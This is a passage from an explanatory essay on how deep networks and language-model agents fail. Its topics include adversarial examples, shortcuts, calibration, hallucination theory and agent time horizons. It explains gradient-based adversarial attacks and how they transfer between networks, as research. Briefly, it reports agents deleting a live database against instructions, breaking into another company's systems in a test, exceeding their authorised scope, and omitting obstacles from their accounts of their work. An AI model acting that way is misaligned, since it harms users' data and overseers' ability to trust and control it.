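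The loss disappeared when the copied layers were also trained on B. Networks that began with layers from A and then had all their layers trained on B beat networks trained only on B by 1.6 percentage points on average. Extra training time doesn't explain the gain, because networks that began with layers from B trained for just as long without a similar improvement. Transfer worked less well between man-made and natural objects than between random halves, though features from a distant task could still be better than random features.

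### What people still had to choose

On Caltech-256, a harder collection, Zeiler and Fergus needed only six training pictures per category to beat a hand-designed system that had used 60. They designed no features for the collection, but their work involved other choices that could also go wrong.

Some design choices concerned the architecture, such as the number of layers and the size of the filters. Using the same filter across a whole picture builds in the knowledge that an edge looks much the same in any part of it. According to *A Survey of the Recent Architectures of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), designers before 2013 worked mainly by trial and error, without knowing exactly why a change helped. New architectures could matter a great deal. Later language models, for example, are based on the transformer, introduced in 2017.

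The data needed more care than before. Zeiler and Fergus found 243 pictures that were in both ImageNet and Caltech-256, so they removed them from the training set and retrained to keep the test fair. Adding data is also the usual way to repair a network. If a network relies on grass to recognise animals, developers usually collect pictures of animals in other places and train it again.

People also chose the objective, the loss function that training reduces. AlexNet and its successor learned to give each image one label, which suited ImageNet. On PASCAL, whose images often contain several objects, Zeiler and Fergus's network scored 79.0%, behind the leading rival's 82.2%. They suspected that the lower score was partly due to a loss function that assumed a single right answer per image.

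## How deep networks fail

A network's test score measures its average performance on one kind of data. Between 2013 and 2020, researchers described five ways networks with excellent scores can fail. Engineers can trace some of these failures to a cause, but they can reliably fix fewer of them.

### Adversarial examples

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues took photographs that AlexNet classified correctly and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a wrong answer of their choice. In one set, AlexNet labelled every altered picture "ostrich". Pixels typically changed by about 0.65% of the range from black to white, which people could hardly see. The researchers called these altered inputs adversarial examples and found one for every image they tried on every network they studied.

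Random noise does far less damage than adversarial changes, which are chosen to make a network fail. In a test on handwritten digits, a network still classified 51% correctly under noise so strong that people could barely read them, while much smaller adversarial changes reduced its accuracy to 0%. Adversarial examples made for one network also caused errors in others, including some trained on entirely different images. An attacker can therefore build them on one network and use them against another whose weights are secret.

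Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, put the weakness down to simple addition. Suppose that a unit adds up 1,000 inputs, each multiplied by a weight of size 0.1. An attacker raises each input by 0.01 if its weight is positive and lowers it by 0.01 if its weight is negative. Every change then pushes the total the same way, and the total moves by

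1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1

If the attacker picked the directions at random, most of the changes would cancel and the total would typically move by only 0.03. The gap between the worst case and the random case widens with the number of inputs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so the total could move by about 150 in the worst case and about 0.4 in the random case.

This suggested a quick attack. Backpropagation can compute the slope of the loss for each pixel as well as for each weight, so the attacker changes every pixel by the same small amount, in whichever direction raises the loss. People could still read the altered handwritten digits, but one network misclassified 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A simple linear classifier misclassified 99.9%, so the weakness is not unique to deep networks.

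The linear explanation of adversarial examples is probably incomplete. A network built from max(0, x) units is exactly linear within small regions of its input space and changes slope at their borders. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, a 2019 paper, found that an image and its adversarial version lie in different regions, and that the adversarial direction crosses more borders than a random one. This refutes the strict version of the explanation, in which the network is exactly linear between the two images. However, a network with many slight changes in slope can still be nearly linear, so small changes to the input may still add up as the explanation claims.

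Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that adversarial examples arise from patterns in images that help predict the label but that people cannot see. Standard training rewards a network for using any pattern that helps, and an attacker can reverse these patterns with a tiny change to the image.

To test this, they altered each training image slightly so that an existing network classified it as something else, then relabelled the image to match. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "cat", though people would still see a dog. They trained a new network on these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on ordinary ones with correct labels.

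| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (ten classes) | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, each class always given the same new label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the last row, the training images look to a person like a different class from the one they are labelled with, yet the network scored far above the 10% that guessing would give on CIFAR-10. The invisible changes to the images must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary pictures of the labelled class. Different networks can learn the same patterns from similar data, which helps to explain why an adversarial example made for one network can fool another.

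Ilyas and colleagues accepted that adversarial examples might also have other causes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, a 2023 reply, objected that if these patterns were as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes examples that use these patterns from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of a particular set of weights. Each explanation may be right for some examples.

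The main repair is adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut the error rate under their attack from 89.4% to 17.9%, while training with random noise hardly helped. The network was still 81.4% confident, on average, in its remaining mistakes. Later researchers found that attacks made of several smaller steps could defeat networks trained against a single step, so they trained against the stronger attacks instead. Such training protects mainly against the kinds of change it includes, and it can lower ordinary accuracy because it discourages the network from using patterns that help. (Formal verification takes a different approach and tries to prove that no harmful change exists within a given range.)

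### Shortcuts

Many failures happen without an attacker. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. One example is relying on grass to recognise animals.

"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" illustrates one such failure with pictures of stars and moons. In the training data, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A simple network learned to classify them perfectly, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned their positions. Classifying by shape, position or number of white pixels would have fitted the training data equally well, so the data did not indicate which rule people wanted. A convolutional network could not have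 taken this shortcut, because it applies the same filters everywhere.

A network can get a good test score by learning a shortcut. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions. As Geirhos and colleagues recount, the network did well on X-rays from the hospitals it had trained on and surprisingly badly on those from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital almost perfectly, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had far more of it than others.

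Suppose two hospitals supply equal numbers of X-rays, and 30% of the first hospital's show pneumonia, compared with 2% of the second's. A program that recognised only the hospital would score 0.76 on the mixed images, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. On images from either hospital alone, it would score 0.5. As with the asthma rule, the mistake would improve the program's score on a further test drawn from the same data.

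Treatment can leave similar clues. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) gives the example of a collapsed lung. Many X-rays labelled with this condition show a chest drain because doctors had already begun treatment. A network that relies on drains may miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

Engineers can hide a suspected cue, balance the data or add images from more hospitals, but finding the cue in the first place is harder. *Mask of Truth* describes tests in which researchers covered different parts of medical images. The scores gave strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays but no sign of them in photographs used to detect glaucoma, an eye disease. Maps of the regions that influenced an answer could mislead, because a network may use the wrong feature within the right region.

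Researchers have made more progress in detecting shortcuts than in explaining them. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a program that realistically alters real X-rays. Experiments with it suggest that leading diagnostic networks still use shortcuts. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) says that shortcut use is well documented but that no known earlier study had identified the internal circuit behind a shortcut in a medical transformer network. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) warns that trying to repair a network by forcing it to ignore differences between groups may remove a shortcut, a real medical difference, or both.

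### Overconfidence

If a network that reads X-rays were less confident when it was likely to be wrong, a hospital could send the doubtful X-rays to a doctor. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) tested whether networks' confidence matched their accuracy. They sorted each network's answers into 15 groups by confidence and measured the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group. If a network's average confidence in a group is 90% and 75% of its answers are right, the gap is 15 percentage points. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size.

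On CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, a five-layer network of a 1990s design had a calibration error (the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy) of 4.85%. A network with 110 layers was more accurate, but its calibration error was 16.53%, and its confidence was usually too high.

The loss function may be one reason networks become overconfident. Once a network classifies nearly every training image correctly, it can still reduce the loss, −log p, by raising p, the probability it assigns to the correct class. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the loss from 0.105 to 0.010. The network also becomes more confident in its wrong answers on new images. In one training run, the share of wrong answers on test images fell from 29% to 27% even as the loss on those images grew. Guo and colleagues found that networks tended to be worse calibrated when they were deeper,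 wider, or trained with less pressure to keep weights small, but they did not claim to have proved the cause.

Their best repair, temperature scaling, adjusts a single number. A network gives each class k a score zₖ and converts the scores to probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides them all by the same number T:

pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

If the scores for three classes are 4, 1 and 0, the network is 94% confident in the first class at T = 1 and 74% confident at T = 2. Changing T doesn't change the order of the classes, so accuracy stays the same. Engineers choose the T that gives the lowest loss on labelled images set aside from training. This reduced the 110-layer network's calibration error from 16.53% to 1.26%.

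Not all newer designs continued the trend towards overconfidence. In 2021 Matthias Minderer and colleagues found that some of the latest image networks, especially those without convolutions, were among the best calibrated. Researchers still study temperature scaling, and *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) works out some of its elementary mathematical properties.

Temperature scaling takes little computation and works well as long as new data resemble the images used to choose the temperature, T. *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) describes the standard version as a method for a single domain, or source of data. A single value of T cannot lower a network's confidence only on images from an unfamiliar camera.

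### A new test for ImageNet

By 2019 researchers had been comparing networks on the same ImageNet pictures for almost a decade, long enough that they might have fitted their designs to those pictures. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building a new test set of 10,000 pictures from the same website and a similar period. They repeated the original labelling process as closely as they could.

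| System | Original test | New test | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors (hand-designed features) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| PNASNet (best on the original test) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

Here a system gets only one guess per picture. (The Fisher-vector system was the researchers' own version, and weaker than the best published one.) The drops were far too large to be chance, but the ranking hardly changed. Across all the systems, accuracy on the new test was approximately

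new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

Each point gained on the old test brought slightly more than a point on the new one, so later networks lost less accuracy between the two tests than earlier ones did. This is good evidence that the progress was real, because the later networks should have lost more if designers had mainly been fitting them to the old pictures.

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest pictures they had collected, the models scored almost exactly as they had on the original test. Small decisions about which pictures to include can move a score by more than ten points, even when researchers are trying to reproduce a test.

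The ranking of models can change with larger changes in the data. Of the spam filters described earlier, the one that did better on familiar mail did worse on every other collection. Performance can also drop on new data from the same institution. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) reports that a network for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays scored 0.76 on its first dataset and 0.67 on a second from the same institution, again on a scale where guessing gives 0.5.

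### Equal scores, different behaviour

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) compared networks with the same design and training data. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other chance details of training. They also made 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million other images, and varied only the final stage of its training.

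The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation among copies in brackets. ObjectNet is a collection of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

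Two copies of ResNet-50 with nearly the same score on ordinary images could easily differ by three or four points on pixelated ones. The score on ordinary images hardly helped to predict which copy would do better, and a copy that did well on one kind of damaged image did not reliably do well on another.

D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification. The training data and the test score do not contain enough information to single out one of the many networks that score equally well, so chance determines which one training produces. They contrast this with a case in which doctors had drawn ink marks around skin lesions they thought were cancerous, and a network had to use the ink to get the best possible test score. With underspecification, an equally accurate network that relies on better evidence may exist, but nothing in the training process favors it.

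Networks that perform almost equally well on a standard test can differ in ways the test does not reveal. Ten networks that detected diabetic eye disease differed only in their starting weights for the last stage of training. Their scores varied more on images from a camera type they had not trained on than on the standard test. Two of them had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar camera types but differed clearly on the fifth. In language tasks, networks with almost the same accuracy at working out whom a pronoun refers to relied to different degrees on stereotypes about men's and women's jobs.

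Nobody can tell from the ordinary test score which copy of a network will fail. The practical remedy is to write down the behaviour the system needs, test for it directly and choose a copy that passes. This works only for conditions that somebody thought to test. Builders of expert systems faced a similar limit, but they did not have to worry that two copies of the same rules would behave differently.

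### Learning random labels

Even success on ordinary test images is hard to explain. Earlier learning theory predicted good results on new cases if the set of possible rules was small compared with the number of examples. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested whether this could explain the success of deep networks. They replaced the labels of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images with random ones, so the networks could learn only which image had which label.

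A network with about 1.6 million weights reached 100% accuracy on training images that had been given random labels, but it scored 9.8% on test images, no better than guessing. When trained on the true labels, the same network also reached 100% on the training images and scored about 86% on test images. On ImageNet, a larger network learned random labels for 95.2% of more than a million training images.

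The finite-set formula given earlier shows why this was a problem for the theory. There are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ ways to give 50,000 images one of ten labels each. A network that can fit any of them must be able to represent at least that many rules, and the natural logarithm of this number is about 115,000. To guarantee an error rate below 15% with 99% confidence, the formula then requires at least

(115,129 + 4.6) / 0.15 ≈ 770,000 examples

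The network had achieved an error rate of about 14% with 50,000. The theorem is still true, but it gives no useful guarantee here.

More refined bounds have the same problem. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension depends on which labellings a set of rules can fit. Rademacher complexity measures how well the rules can fit random labels, and these networks fit them almost perfectly. Uniform stability measures how much the result of training can change when one example changes, but it ignores the labels. All these measures have the same value for true labels and random ones, so they cannot explain why a network trained on true labels does well on new images while one trained on random labels fails.

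The usual precautions against memorising do not explain most of this success either. Test accuracy was about 86% without them, and adding shifted copies of the images and a penalty on large weights raised it to about 89%. An explanation has to consider the actual data and which of the many perfect fits gradient descent tends to find. Zhang and colleagues showed that for linear models it finds one with small weights, but they had no comparable result for deep networks. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats the experiment as a puzzle for the view that good generalisation requires a simple set of possible rules.

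Engineers therefore cannot predict much about a network's performance from its number of weights. They have to rely mainly on tests, which have the weaknesses already described.

### What larger networks and broader data improved

Despite these failures, deep networks made far fewer mistakes than the systems they replaced. The best network that Recht and colleagues tested left the right label out of its first five guesses for about 10% of the new pictures. The best system with hand-designed features had failed on 26.2% in the 2012 contest, on pictures that were probably easier. Systems with hand-designed features also lost accuracy on the new test, and shortcuts such as the asthma rule appear in readable models too.

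Larger networks and broader training data also made some of the failures much less severe. BiT's accuracy was nearly three times ResNet-50's on pixelated images and twice as high on ObjectNet, although its lead on ordinary pictures was only about ten points. Any two copies of ResNet-50 disagreed on 51% of ObjectNet images, compared with 25% for BiT. BiT was both larger and trained on broader data, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

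More data do not remove a misleading pattern if the new data also contain it. The review *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* describes a test of 20 large networks for examining tissue samples, using images from 34 medical centres. Several grouped the images more by medical centre than by biology. This alone does not prove that they used the centre to make decisions, but in controlled experiments, networks with more access to such technical cues made more errors.

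## Language models and agents, 2018–2026

AlexNet learned from pictures that people had labelled. A language model is a network that learns to predict the next word of a passage, and it needs no labels because the text already contains the right answer. In 2018 OpenAI and Google showed that a network trained on large amounts of ordinary text could then learn many language tasks from few labelled examples. (Google's network learned to fill in missing words instead of predicting the next one.) Within a few years, larger models could do many of these tasks from a written instruction alone.

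### Predicting the next word

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. Training reduces the usual loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. IBM's speech recogniser had estimated the same kind of probability, but only from the previous two words. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the errors this limit causes. "She lost it and was completely out of" should end with "her mind", and the same sentence with "He" should end with "his mind". A program that uses only the words "out of" must treat the two alike, so it gets at least half of them wrong.

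The transformer, a Google design, lets each position use all the earlier ones. For every token, a layer computes three lists of numbers: a query q, a key k and a value v. To update the token "of", it compares that token's query with the key of each token so far and gives token i the weight

exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

where d is the length of the query and key lists. It then adds up the values in these proportions. If q·k/√d is 3 for "She" and 0 for each of the other seven words, "She" gets 74% of the weight, and the prediction can depend on it. Nobody tells the network that pronouns matter here. During training a computer can also process every position of a passage at once, which made it practical to learn from far more text.

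Language models store facts as a by-product of training. A model lowers its loss on "The capital of Australia is" by raising the probability of "Canberra", so it stores the fact in its weights without anyone entering it. Lenat had thought that statistics about words could not resolve the ambiguity in sentences like the one about the police and the demonstrators. By 2019, a language model with extra training on similar sentences answered about 90% of the Winograd Schema Challenge correctly, although some of the test sentences had been on the web for years.

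The resulting store is much broader than Cyc, but it has no separate entries. An engineer can look up one of Cyc's assertions and delete it, but each fact in a language model depends on many weights, and each of those weights also affects other facts. The facts also have no dates. If a company changed its director last year, most of the training text may still name the old one.

### The same fact, asked differently

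A language model may correctly answer "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" (Mary Lee Pfeiffer) but fail on "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" Lukas Berglund and colleagues named this the reversal curse in 2023. In their test on celebrities, GPT-4 named the parent 79% of the time when given the celebrity, but named the celebrity only 33% of the time when given the parent. *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025) notes that the effect appeared in models of every size.

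One proposed cause is that training on "A's mother is B" raises the probability of B after A, but not of A after B. When "A's mother is B" is in the prompt, models can usually infer that B's child is A, so the weakness lies in what they stored during training. A symbolic program with one rule linking "mother" and "child" would answer questions in either direction.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that a fair test has to use statements that are still true when reversed. "Penguins are birds" does not mean that birds are penguins, and a model should not say so. The paper studies models that fill in hidden words anywhere in a passage, which are less prone to the reversal curse.

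Rewording a task can also change the result. Rabanser and colleagues gave agents five paraphrases of each task, similar to changing "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan". They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Some lost much more accuracy than others, and the newest were generally only modestly better. Most of the models coped well with random tool failures that the researchers introduced. An older rule-based program that didn't understand a paraphrase would probably have reported an error, whereas an agent may simply do something different.

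### Changing one fact

Since retraining a large model is expensive, researchers have tried to edit single facts. Many methods treat a layer's table of weights W as a store that turns a key k (the numbers that represent, say, "Ann's brother") into a value Wk that leads to the answer. To make the answer v* instead, the simplest method changes the table to

W′ = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (k·k)

The new table turns k into exactly v*, but the output for any other key k₂ also shifts by the change in k's output multiplied by (k·k₂)/(k·k). If that ratio is 0.3, the second key receives 30% of a change meant only for the first. More elaborate methods choose an update that disturbs other known keys less.

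An edit should also change whatever follows from the new fact. The benchmark RippleEdits, described in *PropMEND* (2025), tests this with six kinds of question. The table gives scores from *SUIT* (2025) for three editing methods on 100 real edits about well-known subjects. The questions in the table are invented to show what each row tests, and are based on an edit adding that Ann, a novelist, has a brother called Ben.

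| Question after the edit | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is Ben's sister? | 19% | 21% | 26% |
| Where was Ann's brother born? | 26% | 48% | 50% |
| Who is the brother of the woman who wrote Ann's novel? | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Who is the brother of (Ann's pen name)? | 13% | 100% | 100% |
| Who is Ann's other brother? (should not change) | 7% | 100% | 100% |
| Where was Ann born? (should not change) | 22% | 60% | 50% |

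The two newer methods reliably inserted the fact itself, even under another name. They mostly failed on its logical consequences, and the edited models often gave wrong answers about other facts that should not have changed. Some rows may be based on few cases. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which used the same benchmark on a different type of model, had only eight or nine edits available for one comparison of logical consequences. Many of its edits had also failed the first check, because names made of several tokens are harder to insert.

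*Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that changing a model's weights to teach it a new fact gives average scores below 50% on related facts, and that putting the new fact in the prompt gives better results. Many commercial systems do something similar by searching for documents and adding them to the prompt. People can read, date and correct those documents, although the model may still answer from its weights.

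### Why models invent facts

Language models also produce plausible but false statements, known as hallucinations. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) mentions lawyers who had to pay $5,000 for submitting court cases that they believed were real but a model had invented. The paper shows that a model that predicts text well should hallucinate even under ideal conditions. Kalai and colleagues extended the argument to questions with "I don't know" as a possible answer. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

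Their proof uses a language model to classify statements as true or false. It assumes that the training text is all true and that the number of plausible false statements, E, is much larger than the number of true ones. The classifier labels a statement true if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, and false otherwise.

1. Suppose the judge accepts a share f of the false statements. There are f × E of these, each with a probability above 1/E, so the model produces false statements at least f of the time.
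2. Suppose the judge rejects true statements that make up a share g of the training text. A calibrated model then gives rejected statements a total probability of about g. Each has at most 1/E, so the few true ones account for very little of this, and most of it goes to false statements.

The model's error rate is therefore at least about f + g. The judge's error rate on an equal mixture of true and false statements is (f + g)/2. So when true and false statements are hard to tell apart, a calibrated model must produce false ones at least about twice as often as the judge makes mistakes.

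Birthdays are hard in this sense because they follow no pattern. If the training text never gives a person's birthday, the model has no evidence favoring any of the 365 dates. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how often such gaps will come up by counting the items that occur exactly once. If 20% of the birthday mentions in the text are the only mention of that person's birthday, about 20% of further mentions from the same source would concern someone whose birthday had not yet appeared. Kalai and colleagues conclude that, in this case, a model trained only to predict text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

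The exact theorem subtracts some correction terms. For a perfectly calibrated model, it guarantees an error rate of at least about 8% with a million training examples and 18% with 100 million. The theorem allows a model to be right about facts it has met only once, since a network can memorise a single mention. In practice, though, one mention changes the weights only slightly, and models are far more accurate on often-repeated facts such as Einstein's birthday. The number of facts that appear only once is used to estimate how much is missing from the training data.

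After training a model to predict text, developers train it further on example answers and on ratings of its replies. This further training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". If two models can each answer 70 out of 100 questions, one that leaves the rest blank scores 70, while one that guesses and gets three more right scores 73.

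They propose telling the model in each question that a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only if p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. So answering is worthwhile only when confidence exceeds t.

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence |
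|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | +0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

With t = 0.75, the model that left 30 questions blank keeps its 70 points, while the one that guessed falls to 73 − 27 × 3 = −8. (The paper lists the penalty for each wrong answer at this t as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

I find the link between missing facts and errors more convincing than the claim about grading. Kalai and colleagues prove the link, though for an idealised model. The claim about grading is an argument about incentives, and they did not train a model under the new scoring to see whether it made up fewer facts. Three of the four worked at OpenAI, which could choose to train its models for something other than leaderboard scores.

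Models can also make errors when the question contains all the information they need. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". It received the word as tokens such as "EEP" and "SEE" rather than as individual letters. A related model, R1, answered correctly by spelling the word out first. Search can supply missing facts, but when it finds nothing, ordinary grading still rewards guessing.

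The proposed scoring also needs a model that is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. A model that is 70% confident in every answer and right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can use its confidence to pick out the wrong answers. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Recent models had also become better at separating successes from failures on one of the two benchmarks, but not on the other, where some of the newest models did worse.

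General hallucination rates are harder to find for models released in 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports hallucination tests on cases that users had flagged. These tests can show whether a new model improves on an old one, but not how often either invents facts in ordinary use.

### Errors over many steps

An agent runs a language model in a loop. The model writes a request, such as a command to run a program, ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, and a single mistake ruins the task, the chance of completing 100 steps is

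0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

An 80% chance would require each step to succeed about 99.8% of the time.

This simple model leaves out the agent's ability to correct its mistakes. If the agent finds and repairs nine mistakes out of ten, only 0.1% of steps leave a mistake uncorrected, and the chance of success rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes agents' progress on longer tasks mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, together with better reasoning and tool use.

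An agent can recover only from mistakes that can be undone. It can rewrite code that fails a test, but it may not be able to restore deleted data. Rabanser and colleagues cite a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

### Half the time, or four times in five

METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can do. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times skilled people on software tasks, runs an agent several times on each task, and fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the human time. The agent's 50% horizon is the human time, not the agent's own working time, at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

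The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's 50% horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon as 27 minutes. If steps failed independently, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon (ln 0.8/ln 0.5), or 93 minutes. The much shorter measured figure suggests that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty, so the agent fails some short ones and completes some long ones.

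METR's results for GPT-5 fit this. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to its 50% horizon at the time, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, which are the only tasks where running it again would help.

With a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) raised the 50% estimate for Opus 4.5 to about 5 hours 20 minutes, though it later corrected an error affecting its figures. Estimates for newer models are longer but very uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. METR could only estimate that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, because it had too few tasks that were hard enough. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at roughly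 4 hours.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a graph based on 50% success does not address reliability at all. METR does not report a 99% horizon because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. It expects higher thresholds to show a similar trend. Even if they do, the tasks that models can complete that reliably at any given time could be far too short for many uses.

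The tasks are also tidier than most work because they are self-contained and a program can score them. Witkin adds in *Against the METR graph* that very few of them penalize mistakes, which makes recovery easier than it would be for an agent handling payments.

Figures from real work are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI warned that part of the gain may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegated, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana*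 (2026).

From such data, Naam calculates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his own allowance for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. These figures are not directly comparable with METR's, because METR times people who are new to a task, and a researcher who knows the project may need far less time for the same work. But they are more useful than a 16-hour benchmark score for deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised at a company.

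### Consistency apart from skill

An average success rate of 60% could mean that an agent always completes the same 60% of tasks, or that each task is a gamble. Rabanser and colleagues measured the difference by running every task five times. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its attempts at one task, its consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)²

The score is 1 for five successes or five failures, 0.36 for four successes, and 0.04 for three. It measures consistency rather than skill, so an agent that always fails also scores 1.

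The researchers tested 15 models on 165 general research tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks. The airline benchmark originally had 50 tasks, but 24 contained errors. Consistency was low for all the models, even though the researchers turned off deliberate randomness in the output wherever the settings allowed. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. A combined score for consistency, robustness and predictability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and hardly any on the research tasks.

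Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a problem. The formula for consistency may also contribute, because a model's score drops from 1 to 0 when the model goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time. Two benchmarks are a narrow basis for conclusions about agents in general.

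Some developers now publish how often a model answers the same question correctly on every one of several attempts. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that, in a test of financial and data analysis, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. If every question had been equally hard and the attempts independent, that would correspond to 91% accuracy on a single attempt. A user who asked each question once would not learn which answers might change on another attempt.

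Users also cannot always rely on an agent's account of its work. TheZvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the safety report for these models, quotes OpenAI's finding that the models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles they had met.

Other failures in 2026 came from agents that did not follow instructions and did more than people had authorised. More skill would not have prevented these failures. In July, OpenAI agents in a security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

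## Formal checks on learned systems

Neither a language model's stated confidence nor its account of its own work establishes whether its answer is right. For some tasks, however, a separate program can check the answer by fixed rules. Researchers have therefore brought symbolic methods back in a new role, to accept or reject answers that learned systems propose.

A proof is much harder to find than to check. Ju and Dong (2026), in a review of AI for mathematics, describe the rapid growth in the number of possible sequences of proof steps as a severe limit on the early symbolic programs. For a ten-step proof with ten options at each step, a network that always ranks a correct step among its best two would cut the search from ten billion sequences to 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Checking the finished proof takes only ten steps and requires no judgement. The network can often be wrong, because a bad suggestion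 wastes time but cannot get into an accepted proof.

### One theorem in Lean

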